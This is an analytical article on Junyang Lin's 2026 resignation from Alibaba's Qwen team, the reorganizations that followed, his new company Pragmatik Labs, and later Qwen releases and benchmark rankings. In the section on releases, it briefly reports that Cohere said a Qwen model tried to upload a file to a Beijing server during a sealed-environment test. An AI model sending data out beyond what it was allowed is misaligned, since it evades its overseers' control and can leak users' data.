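Still, Alibaba didn't fight very hard to keep him. It accepted his resignation within two days, and VentureBeat relays an unverified account of the staff meeting in which an executive said the company could not keep him at any cost. If that account is accurate, someone may have suggested meeting whatever conditions Lin had, and Alibaba preferred to let him go. But letting him go after he resigned does not amount to dismissing him.

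### Whether he refused a smaller job

The plan would have left Lin with less to manage, and LatePost thought this probably had something to do with his decision to resign. But neither LatePost nor 36Kr reports that Lin refused a particular job, or describes a meeting at which a manager offered him one, set a deadline or told him to take it or leave. He may have resigned as soon as he understood the plan, without waiting for an offer.

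Dotey's post contains a more serious allegation, that new managers had bypassed Lin and were directing his team. If so, he had lost part of his job before he resigned. But dotey attributed this only to "others", and it may be an exaggerated version of the report that Hao Zhou answered to Jingren Zhou rather than Lin.

Lin's behavior in his last days suggests that something changed quickly. LatePost reported that only the week before, he was still sharing job advertisements for the Qwen coding agent. He would have had little reason to recruit for his team if he had known he was about to lose most of it. Alibaba's chief talent officer later admitted that the company had communicated the reorganization badly, so Lin may have learned important parts of it late. This would also explain how he could launch a set of models one evening and resign the next afternoon.

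Aakash Gupta, another commentator on X whom Vonng quotes, interpreted the same dates differently. Lin's team had released the largest Qwen3.5 model in mid-February, then the medium-sized models and finally the small ones. Gupta concluded that Lin had finished the work he had committed to, then left because he wouldn't get the resources or organization he needed for the next generation. This is possible, since someone secretly planning to leave has to keep recruiting and posting as usual. But Gupta's explanation fits less well with Alibaba's poor communication and Chen's belief that Lin hadn't wanted to go.

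### Whether he resigned over a disagreement

The evidence of a disagreement is stronger. The summary of Caixin's profile attributes the split to differences over strategy and the lab's structure, and LatePost reported that the reorganization plan went against Lin's views on how to develop models. The plan would therefore have been a defeat for him even if his title hadn't changed.

Some people outside Alibaba suspected another dispute, over how the company judged its researchers. Xinyu Yang, a researcher at the rival Chinese lab DeepSeek, complained on X that Alibaba was judging a model team by "DAU metrics" (daily active users, the number of people who open an app on a given day). That would be a strange way to judge Lin, whose team didn't run the Qwen app. Neither VentureBeat nor Vonng gives any sign that Yang had inside knowledge. Lu's insider gave another explanation, the internal race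 with Steven Hoi. That account is also compatible with a resignation, because Lin could have left the race without having lost it.

The smaller job and the technical disagreement are hard to separate because the same plan caused both. If Lin would have stayed had the lab divided the team but left him in charge of every group, then his authority mattered more to him; otherwise, the disagreement did. Nobody has reported asking him whether he would have stayed.

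Lin has said little about why he left. He gave no reason in his post on X, and his later essay is about training methods and computer systems. When he announced a new company in August, The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* (2026) quoted him on linguistics but not on Alibaba, and he didn't respond to the site's request for comment.

Lin most likely resigned because Tongyi Lab was about to break up his team, which he thought was a mistake and which would also have reduced his role. Chen's remark fits this as well as it fits a dismissal. "Pushed out" is fair only if it means that Alibaba made the job much less attractive. Recode China AI used the phrase roughly this way when it wrote that the reorganization, fights over resources and pressure to make money seemed to have "pushed Lin out".

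### Lin's company, Pragmatik Labs

LatePost reported on 4 March that several investors and large companies had already been in contact with Lin, some hoping he would start a company and others offering him a job. In May, according to The Next Web, The Information reported that he was trying to raise several hundred million dollars at a valuation of $2 billion.

Lin announced the company, Pragmatik Labs, on X on 11 August 2026. It is based in Shanghai and develops digital AI agents for office work and physical ones for real environments. The name comes from pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. If a dinner guest asks, "Can you pass the salt?", the right response is to pass it, not to say yes. An agent has to understand instructions the same way. Lin wrote that he had studied linguistics because a friend recommended pragmatics to him. The Next Web reports that his first degree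 was in English literature, which supports the Caixin summary over the outlets that reported computer science.

Two venture capital firms, Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), led the first investment. Tencent, one of Alibaba's main competitors, also took part, as did the Shanghai Future Industries Fund, which has 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), all from the city government. The Next Web found the Shanghai fund listed in Lin's post and noted that the major reports had missed it.

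| Financing | Amount raised | Valuation | New investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Several hundred million dollars | $2 billion | Gaorong Ventures, HSG, Tencent, Shanghai Future Industries Fund |
| November 2026 | Tens of millions of dollars | $5 billion | HyT Capital, CDH Investments, the carmaker Geely and others |

The amounts and valuations come from TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Lin himself gave no valuation in August. The higher valuation, $5 billion, calls for some caution. If the company raised less than $100 million at that valuation, a few new investors set the price of the whole company by buying less than 2 percent of it. The company had no model, product or demonstration in August, and investors were paying mainly for Lin's reputation and the people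 he might recruit.

Lin's fundraising shows that he had good alternatives to staying at Alibaba, which probably made it easier for him to resign, but it doesn't show that he left to start a company. The first report of the fundraising came about two months after his exit, and LatePost described investors approaching him. Someone who leaves a job over a reorganization may well start a company afterwards because investors offer to fund it.

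Lin's new company, Pragmatik, lets him continue the robotics work he started at Qwen and organize it as he likes. But Alibaba was also moving its models toward agents and robots, so it did not force him to leave by rejecting that work.

### Yu at ByteDance and Hui at Meta

Yu found a new job much faster. On 13 March, KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* reported that he had joined ByteDance's Seed division to oversee post-training for visual models and multimodal interaction. ByteDance had not responded to questions. Tech Buzz China's profile gives the same job, with a start date of 12 March, and still listed him at ByteDance in June. That makes it less likely that the report was wrong, but the profile may rely on the same news coverage, and it isn't a statement from ByteDance or Yu.

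If the start date is right, Yu changed companies within eight or nine days. Hiring someone for a senior research post usually takes longer, so he was probably talking to ByteDance before he left Alibaba. He may have started looking because he had heard about Hao Zhou, or ByteDance may have approached him with a better offer. Chang Zhou had made the same move in 2024.

Losing his position to Hao Zhou would explain Yu's departure better than a belief in integrated teams would. ByteDance, which he joined, already divided work on its main models by training stage, according to LatePost, and his new job there covered one stage for one group of models.

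Hui's move to Meta is even weaker evidence about the split, since he left about two months before LatePost reported it. Neither move makes clear whether Yu or Hui agreed with Lin about how to build models, so Lin's public arguments can't be taken as the reason all three men left.

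## Alibaba's response and the reorganizations that followed

Alibaba's leaders met the staff of Tongyi Lab about 13 hours after Junyang Lin's post on X, and a day before they accepted his resignation. Over the following months, the company moved the lab out of Alibaba Cloud, renamed it, merged it with a team from the shopping business and took it away from Jingren Zhou. In September it appointed a new head of Qwen's language models. Alibaba has not announced whether it carried out or dropped the plan to divide the Qwen team by function, so the best evidence is who ran each part of the work after Lin left.

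### The staff meeting of 4 March

36Kr published the fullest account of the meeting, which has two English versions, one by Cheng and one by Geopolitechs. Recode China AI's shorter account includes several blunter remarks but doesn't say who passed them on.

Dayiheng Liu spoke for the Qwen staff. He and his colleagues asked about the restructuring, Hao Zhou's arrival, the direction of the models and the team's share of resources. Eddie Wu, Jiang Fang and Jingren Zhou answered. People from the lab's other teams also attended, perhaps including some who would have absorbed parts of the Qwen team under the plan.

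36Kr reported that Liu then led reinforcement learning, while LatePost reported that he led pretraining. Reinforcement learning appears in both English versions of 36Kr's article, so the discrepancy is probably not a translation error. But LatePost, as 杨 cites it, also reported that Liu was standing in for Bowen Yu in post-training. If Liu was already doing so on the afternoon of 4 March, both outlets could be right.

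The executives told the staff that the changes were an expansion of Qwen, not a reduction, and would need more resources. They denied that the changes were connected to internal politics. Jiang Fang said that the company wanted to bring in more talent and that new people always change how a team is organized. She admitted, in Geopolitechs' translation, "We didn't communicate this organizational change well enough."

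The executives' answer was compatible with LatePost's report that Lin would have less to manage. A lab can grow while a team leader's job gets smaller if it puts new researchers in separate groups under new managers. Neither 36Kr nor Recode China AI reports that the executives promised to drop or delay the plan.

The executives' denial of infighting is little evidence either way, because they were unlikely to confirm a power struggle in front of the whole lab. Lu's insider also described a rivalry among the lab's research leaders.

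Staff put their hardest questions to Jingren Zhou, asking why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud when Alibaba's own researchers were short of chips and could hire only a limited number of people. Zhou was badly placed to answer because he was both Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer and the head of the lab. He conceded that the team had tight resources, attributed the difference to historical reasons and mentioned a broader plan, but gave no details.

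According to Recode China AI, Wu apologized for poor communication about the shortage and insisted that Qwen had always been his first priority. 36Kr used the words "I should have known about this earlier" as a heading without naming the speaker, though they would fit Wu's apology.

The executives also said that competing in large models was a job for all of Alibaba, and that the group would coordinate the development of the base model and its infrastructure. Staff who wanted more chips had reason to welcome this, but it also meant that people outside the Qwen team would make more of the decisions. Lin, by contrast, had wanted the team to have its own infrastructure.

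Recode China AI also reports that Jingren Zhou suggested he too had been sidelined within Alibaba. He may have said this only to calm an angry audience. If he meant it, the plan to split the team is less likely to have been his idea alone. He lost control of the models three months later, which makes the remark more believable.

Some Qwen staff hoped to get Lin back. One wrote that "Qwen is nothing without its people", adapting a line OpenAI's employees had used in November 2023, when their protest helped return Sam Altman as chief executive. Recode China AI reports that Alibaba's head of human resources, evidently Jiang Fang, rejected the idea. She reportedly said the company put nobody on a pedestal and would not make exceptions at any cost.

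36Kr's account doesn't include that remark, and Cheng writes that senior managers were still in close contact with Lin.

### Eddie Wu's letter of 5 March

In his letter to staff the next day, Wu accepted Lin's resignation, kept Jingren Zhou in charge of Tongyi Lab and announced a task force to speed up work on base models. According to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026), Wu would coordinate it with Zhou and Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer. Li (2026), in China Daily's *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up*, refers to Wu Zeming as Fan Yu, the name his colleagues use at Alibaba.

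The task force was supposed to draw on resources from the whole group. Jingren Zhou could decide how the lab used its own chips, but he presumably couldn't order the shopping business to lend the lab engineers, as Eddie Wu could. The task force was thus a direct response to the previous day's complaints, although neither Reuters nor Li reports how many chips or people the lab would get, or when.

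Wu also wrote that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy, spend more on AI research and try harder to recruit leading researchers. The open-source promise was as general as the one about resources, so Alibaba could have kept it by publishing only small models and selling access to the large ones.

Li's article includes the nearest thing to an official explanation of Lin's exit. An Alibaba insider said that Qwen had grown from a base-model project into a strategic project for the whole group, and that the company was adjusting Lin's responsibilities and planned to recruit more top researchers. The insider said this restructuring of roles led to his resignation. The account matches LatePost's on the main point, that Lin resigned after Alibaba changed his job, but omits his technical objections, which a company spokesperson would also have had reason to omit.

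Alibaba issued a separate statement on 5 March denying that staff had resigned as a group, according to *林俊旸出走三个月后，阿里用Token Foundry结束了英雄时代* ("Three months after Lin Junyang's exit, Alibaba ends the age of heroes with Token Foundry"), an opinion column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). The company also said it had never set the base-model team commercial targets such as daily active users.

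The columnist takes this denial as a sign that commercial targets had become a serious issue, but a simpler explanation is that Alibaba was responding to Xinyu Yang of DeepSeek, who had publicly accused it of setting such a target. The denial contradicts Yang but covers only formal targets, and executives can press a research team to help with sales without making that a formal goal.

### Alibaba Token Hub, 16 March

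Alibaba did not immediately replace Lin. Jingren Zhou, the acting head of Qwen, was also responsible for the rest of the lab and Alibaba Cloud's technology, so Liu probably made many of the daily decisions.

Eleven days after the letter, Alibaba created a business group called Alibaba Token Hub, or ATH, and put Eddie Wu directly in charge. Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026) lists the five units that moved into it:

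- Tongyi Lab, which made the models
- the model-as-a-service (MaaS) business, which charges customers for using models that Alibaba runs
- the Qwen unit, which ran the consumer app
- Wukong, which developed AI agents
- AI Innovation

This moved Tongyi Lab out of Alibaba Cloud. Jingren Zhou still ran it, but it was now in the same group as the app and the MaaS business, and all three answered to Wu. *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* (Dou, 2026) reports that Alibaba said ATH would create, deliver and apply tokens, and would be one of its main businesses, alongside e-commerce and cloud computing. In practice, the lab would train a model, the MaaS business would sell its output, and the other units would build products on it.

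Wu's formal authority over the lab may not have grown much, because in 2025 he was also chief executive of Alibaba Cloud. The bigger change was in what the lab had to support. A unit of a cloud company mainly has to help sell cloud services, but in ATH the lab also had to serve an app that was competing with Doubao for users.

The 9 June column on 钛媒体 describes ATH as partly a defensive move to show investors that Alibaba's strategy was still on course after Lin's exit. Alibaba's shares had fallen by more than 20 percent from a recent high, according to the software-written summary of Caixin's article, so investors did have reason to worry. But the company can hardly have designed a group of five business units in the 12 days after the staff meeting, so managers had probably been preparing ATH before Lin resigned. It may have been the broader plan that Jingren Zhou declined to describe.

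### The technology committee, 8 April

Three weeks later, Wu issued a memo setting up a group-wide technology committee with himself as head. In the same memo, he turned Tongyi Lab into the Tongyi large model business unit, with Jingren Zhou still in charge. Wu explained that Alibaba should concentrate its strengths and resources on the most critical battleground. CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* names Zhou, Wu Zeming and Li Feifei as the committee's other core members.

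Zhou became the committee's chief AI architect and gave up his post as chief technology officer (CTO) of Alibaba Cloud. Li Feifei succeeded him as CTO and also took responsibility for the unit's AI infrastructure. Li specializes in databases and distributed systems, and is not the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li.

After 8 April, Zhou no longer had to defend the cloud business to researchers who wanted its chips, as he had on 4 March, and he could argue for the researchers instead. But he could no longer give them what they wanted on his own authority. PAI, the platform that had supplied much of Qwen's infrastructure, belonged to Alibaba Cloud. If the model teams wanted PAI's engineers to fix a slow training system while those engineers were busy with a paying customer, Zhou now had to persuade Li or take the matter to Wu.

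Lin had wanted infrastructure to be closer to the people who trained the models, but the April memo put the heads of infrastructure and model training in different parts of the company. This may have mattered less if Qwen's own infrastructure group survived, but no outlet has reported what happened to it.

### Token Foundry, 8 June

Two months later Alibaba merged the Tongyi business unit with Future Life Lab, a research team in its Taobao and Tmall shopping business, and called the result Token Foundry. Wu ran it directly. Dou reports that Alibaba said the merger would help its base models, apps and MaaS business reinforce one another more effectively.

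Future Life Lab brought two models with it. HappyHorse generates videos, and HappyOyster lets users build digital worlds and move around in them. Zheng Bo, chief scientist of the shopping business, had overseen the lab, and Zhang Di ran it under him. According to DIGITIMES's *Alibaba puts CEO directly in charge of new unit*, Zhang had led development of Kling, a well-known video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and returned to Alibaba in November 2025.

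Alibaba therefore had two teams working on video. One was Tongyi's Wan team, which had released a new video model in April. DIGITIMES suggests the merger could help the company share staff and chips between the teams, but notes that Alibaba didn't give this as a reason. The planned split of the Qwen team would also have reduced duplication, but only within Tongyi Lab, whereas by June Alibaba was combining teams from different parts of the company.

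Jingren Zhou became chief scientist at Alibaba rather than moving to Token Foundry. The company asked him to set up an AI Future Research Institute for long-term research. It called the chief scientist title the highest academic honor in its technical ranks, according to the 9 June column on 钛媒体.

| Date in 2026 | What Jingren Zhou ran | What changed for him |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | Tongyi Lab, and Alibaba Cloud's technology | – |
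| After 4 March | The same, and Qwen as acting head | Took over from Lin for the time being |
| 16 March | The same | Tongyi Lab moved from Alibaba Cloud to ATH |
| 8 April | The Tongyi large model business unit | Became chief AI architect, lost the Alibaba Cloud post |
| 8 June | A new research institute | Became chief scientist, lost the model teams |

钛媒体's *周靖人没走，但阿里AI的决策层正在慢性消耗* ("Zhou Jingren hasn't left, but Alibaba's AI leadership is slowly wearing down"), by another columnist, calls this a demotion disguised as a series of promotions. That fairly describes the change in Zhou's authority. In March he could decide what the Qwen team trained and on which chips, but by mid-June he had lost both powers. It is less clear whether Alibaba pushed him aside. He had spent more than ten years at the company, much of it as a manager, and he may have wanted to do research again. None of the columnists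 cites a source who knew what he wanted.

### The report that Jingren Zhou had resigned

Four days after the June announcement, a rumor spread that Zhou had applied to leave Alibaba. 钛媒体's *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”* ("Executives leave in all manner of ways, and Alibaba's AI needs no number one") cites a 13 June report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 14 June Alibaba called the story pure rumor and said people were organizing to spread it online.

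The columnist who wrote about the disguised demotion suspected that the truth lay somewhere in between, because Alibaba had waited two days to reply. The delay is weak evidence, since 14 June was a Sunday and companies often don't respond to a rumor until it is too widespread to ignore.

Later events support the denial. Zhou was still at Alibaba on 10 September, when he took part in a panel at a technology conference in Shanghai as the company's chief scientist, according to *周靖人走下主舞台* ("Zhou Jingren steps off the main stage"), a column by TrueView on the news site DoNews. He may have considered leaving in June and then changed his mind.

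### Changes to the product teams

Alibaba also reorganized the units that built products on Qwen. In July it combined three lines of AI agents (QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun) into a unit called Qwen Office. Chen Yusen, who had become head of the workplace app DingTalk in June, took charge of the new unit, according to the Hangzhou newspaper article *站上云栖大会主论坛的年轻人* ("The young people on the main stage of the Apsara conference"). Wukong had been one of the five units in ATH, so the merger changed the structure announced in March.

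TrueView writes that by August Alibaba had arranged its AI work in two blocks, both reporting to Wu. One combined the cloud business with T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer. The other contained the AI model laboratory, the consumer app and Qwen Office. The column doesn't explain how this grouping related to ATH and Token Foundry, names Alibaba was still using in September. It may have been a new layer above them or another way of presenting the same units.

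This affected the Qwen researchers in much the same way as the earlier changes. The model developers were in the same group as the app developers, but the people who ran the chips were in a different one.

### Liu's appointment in September

On 21 September, Chinese media noticed a new title for Dayiheng Liu in the programme of Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference. 杨 reports that the programme listed him as head of the Qwen large language model (LLM) project in Token Foundry. Two employees confirmed the appointment to The Information and said it had made the team's leadership clearer after several reorganizations.

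The next day Liu Dayiheng spoke on the main stage after Eddie Wu. 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) ("Qwen's new number one makes his first appearance. Can Liu Dayiheng withstand the pressure?") describes this as his public debut as head of Qwen, after half a year with nobody in that position. Jingren Zhou had filled it temporarily, but when he left in June, the only person clearly above the Qwen team was the group's chief executive.

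Liu was an insider, like Lin. Both were born in 1993 and started at DAMO Academy. Liu's name is on the technical reports for Qwen, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni and Qwen-Image, so he had worked on text, vision, speech and images in the integrated team. The Hangzhou newspaper adds that he turned down a very well-paid recruitment programme at Huawei to join Alibaba. It says he received his doctorate from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in 2021, while 杨 says it was from Sichuan University in 2020.

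Alibaba chose Liu, who had questioned its executives on behalf of Lin's staff, rather than Hao Zhou, whom some of those staff had expected to take over the whole team in March. Liu would have been a strange choice if the executives had wanted to get rid of the old team's people and habits, though choosing him doesn't prove that they had come to agree with Lin about how to organize the work.

Reports differ on how much he took over. The Hangzhou newspaper writes that he formally succeeded Lin and took full charge of Qwen, and 字母榜 also calls him head of Qwen. His title in the programme covers only language models, as does The Information's description of the job. The narrower version is safer because it comes from Alibaba's own programme and from two employees, and the other two articles may have shortened the title. Lin had also been responsible for image generation, speech and robotics.

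TrueView guesses that Alibaba wanted to depend less on any one person. Wu set the strategy and allocated resources, Jingren Zhou oversaw long-term research, and Liu was responsible for developing and delivering the base models. Zhou had presented Alibaba's models alone for 50 minutes at the previous year's conference, but in 2026 four people shared the material and he was not on the programme.

If that was the aim, Alibaba had shifted the dependence to Wu as much as reduced it. Losing Liu would disrupt the models less than losing Lin did, since more people now helped run them. But Wu was directly in charge of Token Foundry while also running one of China's largest companies, and he might have to settle any dispute between Token Foundry's teams.

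### The report that Hao Zhou had left

On 27 November the Qwen team denied another reported departure, that of Hao Zhou. According to TechNode, the story came from an online publisher called "Top华人科创社", and the team said it had repeatedly been the subject of false claims.

*阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026), a newspaper report copied by the financial site 东方财富网, repeats the publisher's description of him as head of Qwen's post-training. In its denial, the team corrected the spelling of his name but not his job, so post-training almost certainly had its own head in November 2026, two months after Liu's appointment.

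### Whether the split took effect

Two of the columns on 钛媒体 treat the split as fact. The 14 June column argues that Qwen's integrated team had to give way to a horizontal "assembly line" once Alibaba wanted its models to support the whole business. The 15 June column says the team had gone from vertical integration to a horizontal division of labor. Neither has a source for this beyond LatePost's March report, which described a plan. The 14 June column itself uses the word "plan" in summarizing that report.

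Evidence about individual people is more helpful. The table puts together what outlets have reported about each part of Qwen's work.

| Work | Just after Lin left | June | September to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen as a whole | Jingren Zhou, acting | Eddie Wu, as head of Token Foundry | Liu, for language models only |
| Pretraining | Liu | Liu | Not reported separately |
| Post-training | Liu, acting; some reports already named Hao Zhou | Liu | Hao Zhou |
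| Programming models | Liu, acting | Liu | Not reported separately |
| Vision-language models | Not reported | Not reported | Shuai Bai, reportedly about to leave |
| Image, speech and video generation | Not reported | Zheng Bo, according to one columnist | Not reported |

The plan was mainly to give pretraining and post-training separate groups, split text from multimodal work, and merge Qwen's staff with the lab's other teams.

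Lin's technical arguments were mostly about separating pretraining from post-training, which doesn't seem to have happened in the spring. Liu ran both for at least some weeks. According to the 9 June column on 钛媒体, he was still in charge of pretraining, post-training and programming models that month, and 字母榜 lists the same three duties for the whole period after Lin left.

These reports may not be independent. Both columns name exactly the functions that LatePost named in March, and could repeat its list without any check that it was still accurate. If so, Hao Zhou may have taken over post-training as early as March, as the summary of Caixin's profile of Lin indicated. He had certainly done so by November.

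Bowen Yu had led post-training in Lin's integrated team, so a separate head of post-training doesn't by itself amount to the functional split. It also matters whether the heads of pretraining and post-training still share a manager within the Qwen team.

Other evidence also suggests that Alibaba divided text from multimodal work. Liu's title mentions only language models, and the 15 June column describes Liu as responsible for the core model teams and Zheng Bo as the central figure in multimodal work. According to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026), Alibaba also presented the two fields separately at the Apsara conference, starting with its language models, followed by Qwen-Image, Qwen-Audio, HappyOyster and the Wan video model under the heading of multimodal models.

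The presentation may not reflect exactly how the teams were organized, however, and the division between them was not clean. IT168 lists an "omni-modal" model, one that handles several kinds of data, among the advances in language models. Qwen4-Max, the base model that Alibaba released in November, could process images without a separate vision model. Liu's researchers must therefore have worked on images as well as text, or worked closely with people who did. Alibaba seems to have separated models that understand images and sound from models that generate them. 36Kr's version of the plan had similarly put image generation in its own group.

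The mergers are the hardest part to check. Token Foundry brought the Wan team and the makers of HappyHorse into one unit, but Wan, Bailing and Qwen had built similar models even when all three were in Tongyi Lab. Qwen-Image and Wan were both still product names in September, but they could have come from one merged team or from two, since a company can keep a product name after moving the staff. No outlet has reported that the Qwen staff who worked on images or speech got new managers.

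The split that LatePost described in March probably didn't take effect in that form. Alibaba may have abandoned it because two of the people who would have had to make it work had left, or because so many staff objected. Or it may have carried out only the parts that reduced duplication. The repeated reorganizations of the larger units would also have made the split difficult to finish, since the lab changed its parent in March, its name in April and its head in June, leaving little time to settle who reported to whom lower down.

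### Liu's position compared with Lin's

Liu's appointment put Qwen's language models under a single leader again, but it didn't restore the team Lin had run, which had its own infrastructure group and expanded freely into work on images, speech and robots. Liu leads one project in a unit that also includes video and digital worlds, and Alibaba Cloud's infrastructure belongs to another part of the company.

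For language models alone, however, the new arrangement could work much like the old one. Lin also had specialized groups under him, and Liu has run both pretraining and post-training.

In March, Hao Zhou reported to Jingren Zhou. Jingren Zhou stopped running the model teams on 8 June, so Hao Zhou must have got a new manager by that summer at the latest, but no outlet has reported who. If it is Liu, one person again controls the main stages of training Qwen's language models. If it is Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, then Liu and Hao Zhou are equals, and a disagreement between them about the next model's training data has to go to Wu.

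## What Qwen released after the departures

Soon after Junyang Lin resigned, outsiders predicted setbacks for Qwen. An investor told 36Kr, in Cheng's English version, that "if this group really leaves", the models could fall behind by at least six months to a year while Alibaba rebuilt the team. Recode China AI didn't expect Alibaba to close its models immediately, but thought it would "almost certainly invest less in open-source efforts". Willison hoped that Qwen3.5 would not be the team's "swan song".

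By 4 December 2026, nine months after Lin's announcement, Alibaba had followed Qwen3.5 with models under four new version numbers.

### Releases from April to December 2026

At the start of April, developers were already using a free version of Qwen3.6-Plus heavily on OpenRouter. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview but published those of two less capable models. Around the same time, Alibaba started charging for Qwen Code, the team's programming tool. It also withheld the weights of its next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Alibaba did not disclose that model's size either.

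On August 3, Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights the following week. It was the first model in the Max line with open weights, but the open version handled only text, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from The Batch. Using the model to read images such as charts still required Alibaba's own service.

In October, the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another open model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed-off environment (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the next month, it said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks.

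Qwen3.8-Max is the only Max model with open weights, although Stan contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier flagships whose weights were open. On the day of the launch, 钛媒体 reported that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would be released openly. One of them was out within three weeks, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The model's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify it and use it commercially.

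The table covers the main language models, several of which also accept images and video. It leaves out the separate image and speech generators.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Parameters | Input | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By early April | Qwen3.6-Plus | – | – | Closed |
| Spring | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | – | – | Closed |
| Spring | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | – | Open |
| Spring | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion, 3 billion active | – | Open |
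| By June | Qwen3.7-Max | Undisclosed | Text | Closed |
| By June | Qwen3.7-Plus | – | Multimodal | Closed |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion, 95 billion active | Text, images, video | Open later in August, text only |
| August | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | – | Open |
| By October | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | – | – | Open |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Text, images, video | Closed |
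| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, about 3 billion active | Text, images, video | Open |

### Pace and openness before and after

| | 4 March 2025 to 3 March 2026 | 4 March to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 12 months | 9 months |
| New version numbers | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.6, Qwen3.7, Qwen3.8, Qwen4 |
| Largest model with open weights | 480 billion parameters (Qwen3-Coder) | 2.4 trillion parameters (Qwen3.8-Max) |
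| Max models | Closed | Closed, except Qwen3.8-Max |
| Open Qwen models since 2023 | More than 400 by March | More than 460 by August |

Qwen's release pace changed less than its version numbers suggest. Its release log lists the first Qwen3 models on 29 April 2025 and two substantial updates to the largest one that July, both still named Qwen3. Alibaba might well have given updates like these a new version number in 2026.

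Even so, the flagships came faster. Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?*, points out that Qwen3.8-Max followed Qwen3.7 by only two months, whereas Moonshot AI took a year to get from Kimi K2 to K3. The comparison is a little unfair to Moonshot, which released K2.5 and K2.6 in between. Most leading developers were updating their models every few months by then, so Qwen was mostly keeping pace with the industry.

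Alibaba kept releasing open models at about the same rate as before. It added roughly 60 between March and August, or about 12 a month. Its average from 2023 to March 2026 was between 10 and 15 a month, depending on when in 2023 the count begins. Each model counts once in these totals, whether it is a tiny speech recognizer or a 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, so the totals are a poor measure of how much Alibaba was giving away.

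The Batch described Qwen3.7-Max as part of a shift from open to closed models that followed the turnover in the team's leadership, although the Max models were also closed while Lin was in charge. The tier just below them became less open in the spring. In February, customers could download a 397-billion-parameter model that was much the same as the paid Qwen3.5-Plus. Qwen3.6-Plus had no such counterpart, and the larger of the two open Qwen3.6 models that The Batch lists had 35 billion parameters.

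Recode China AI's prediction was about investment, which can't be checked directly because Alibaba has not published what it spends on open models. Judged only by the weights Alibaba released, the prediction looked right in June, wrong in August and partly right again in November. The newsletter's writer also expected competition to limit any retreat from open models, because a closed model is hard to sell when DeepSeek gives away a better one. Competition from Moonshot may have had a similar effect in the summer. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it was the only open model ahead of Qwen3.8-Max when Alibaba released the Qwen3.8-Max weights.

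TNW mentions that Alibaba has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, and that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Either could lead Alibaba to keep a flagship model closed, whoever was running the Qwen team.

### Rankings against Kimi, DeepSeek and closed models

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into one score, its Intelligence Index, and occasionally replaces the tests with harder ones. The same model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 57 in June, 46 in August and 29 on another version of the index, so the scores below can be compared only within a row.

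The January row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026). The June scores come from two small websites, *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* and PixelMind AI. They give the same score for Qwen3.7-Max once its 56.6 is rounded, and The Batch also ranked it first among Chinese models. The August scores come from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. The November scores for the two Chinese models come from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026), and the score for the American model comes from Blake's *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (2026).

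| 2026 | Qwen | Kimi | DeepSeek | A leading closed rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Qwen3-Max-Thinking: 40 | K2.5: 47 | V3.2: 42 | – |
| June | Qwen3.7-Max: 57 | K2.6: 54 | V4-Pro: 52 | GPT-5.5: 60 |
| August | Qwen3.8-Max: 56 | K3: 57 | – | Claude Opus 4.8: 56 |
| November | Qwen4-Max: 43 | K3.1 Pro: 46 | – | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |

In January, when Lin was still in charge, Alibaba's best model was 7 points behind Kimi and 2 behind DeepSeek. By June it was ahead of both, but Kimi then regained a small lead and kept it.

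The scores in the November row come from two articles published six days apart. The articles probably used the same version of the index, since 58 was the top score in November but only the fifth-highest in August, when The Batch reported it for Qwen3.8-Max. If so, Qwen4-Max was 15 points behind the best closed model, a much larger gap than Qwen3.7-Max had in June.

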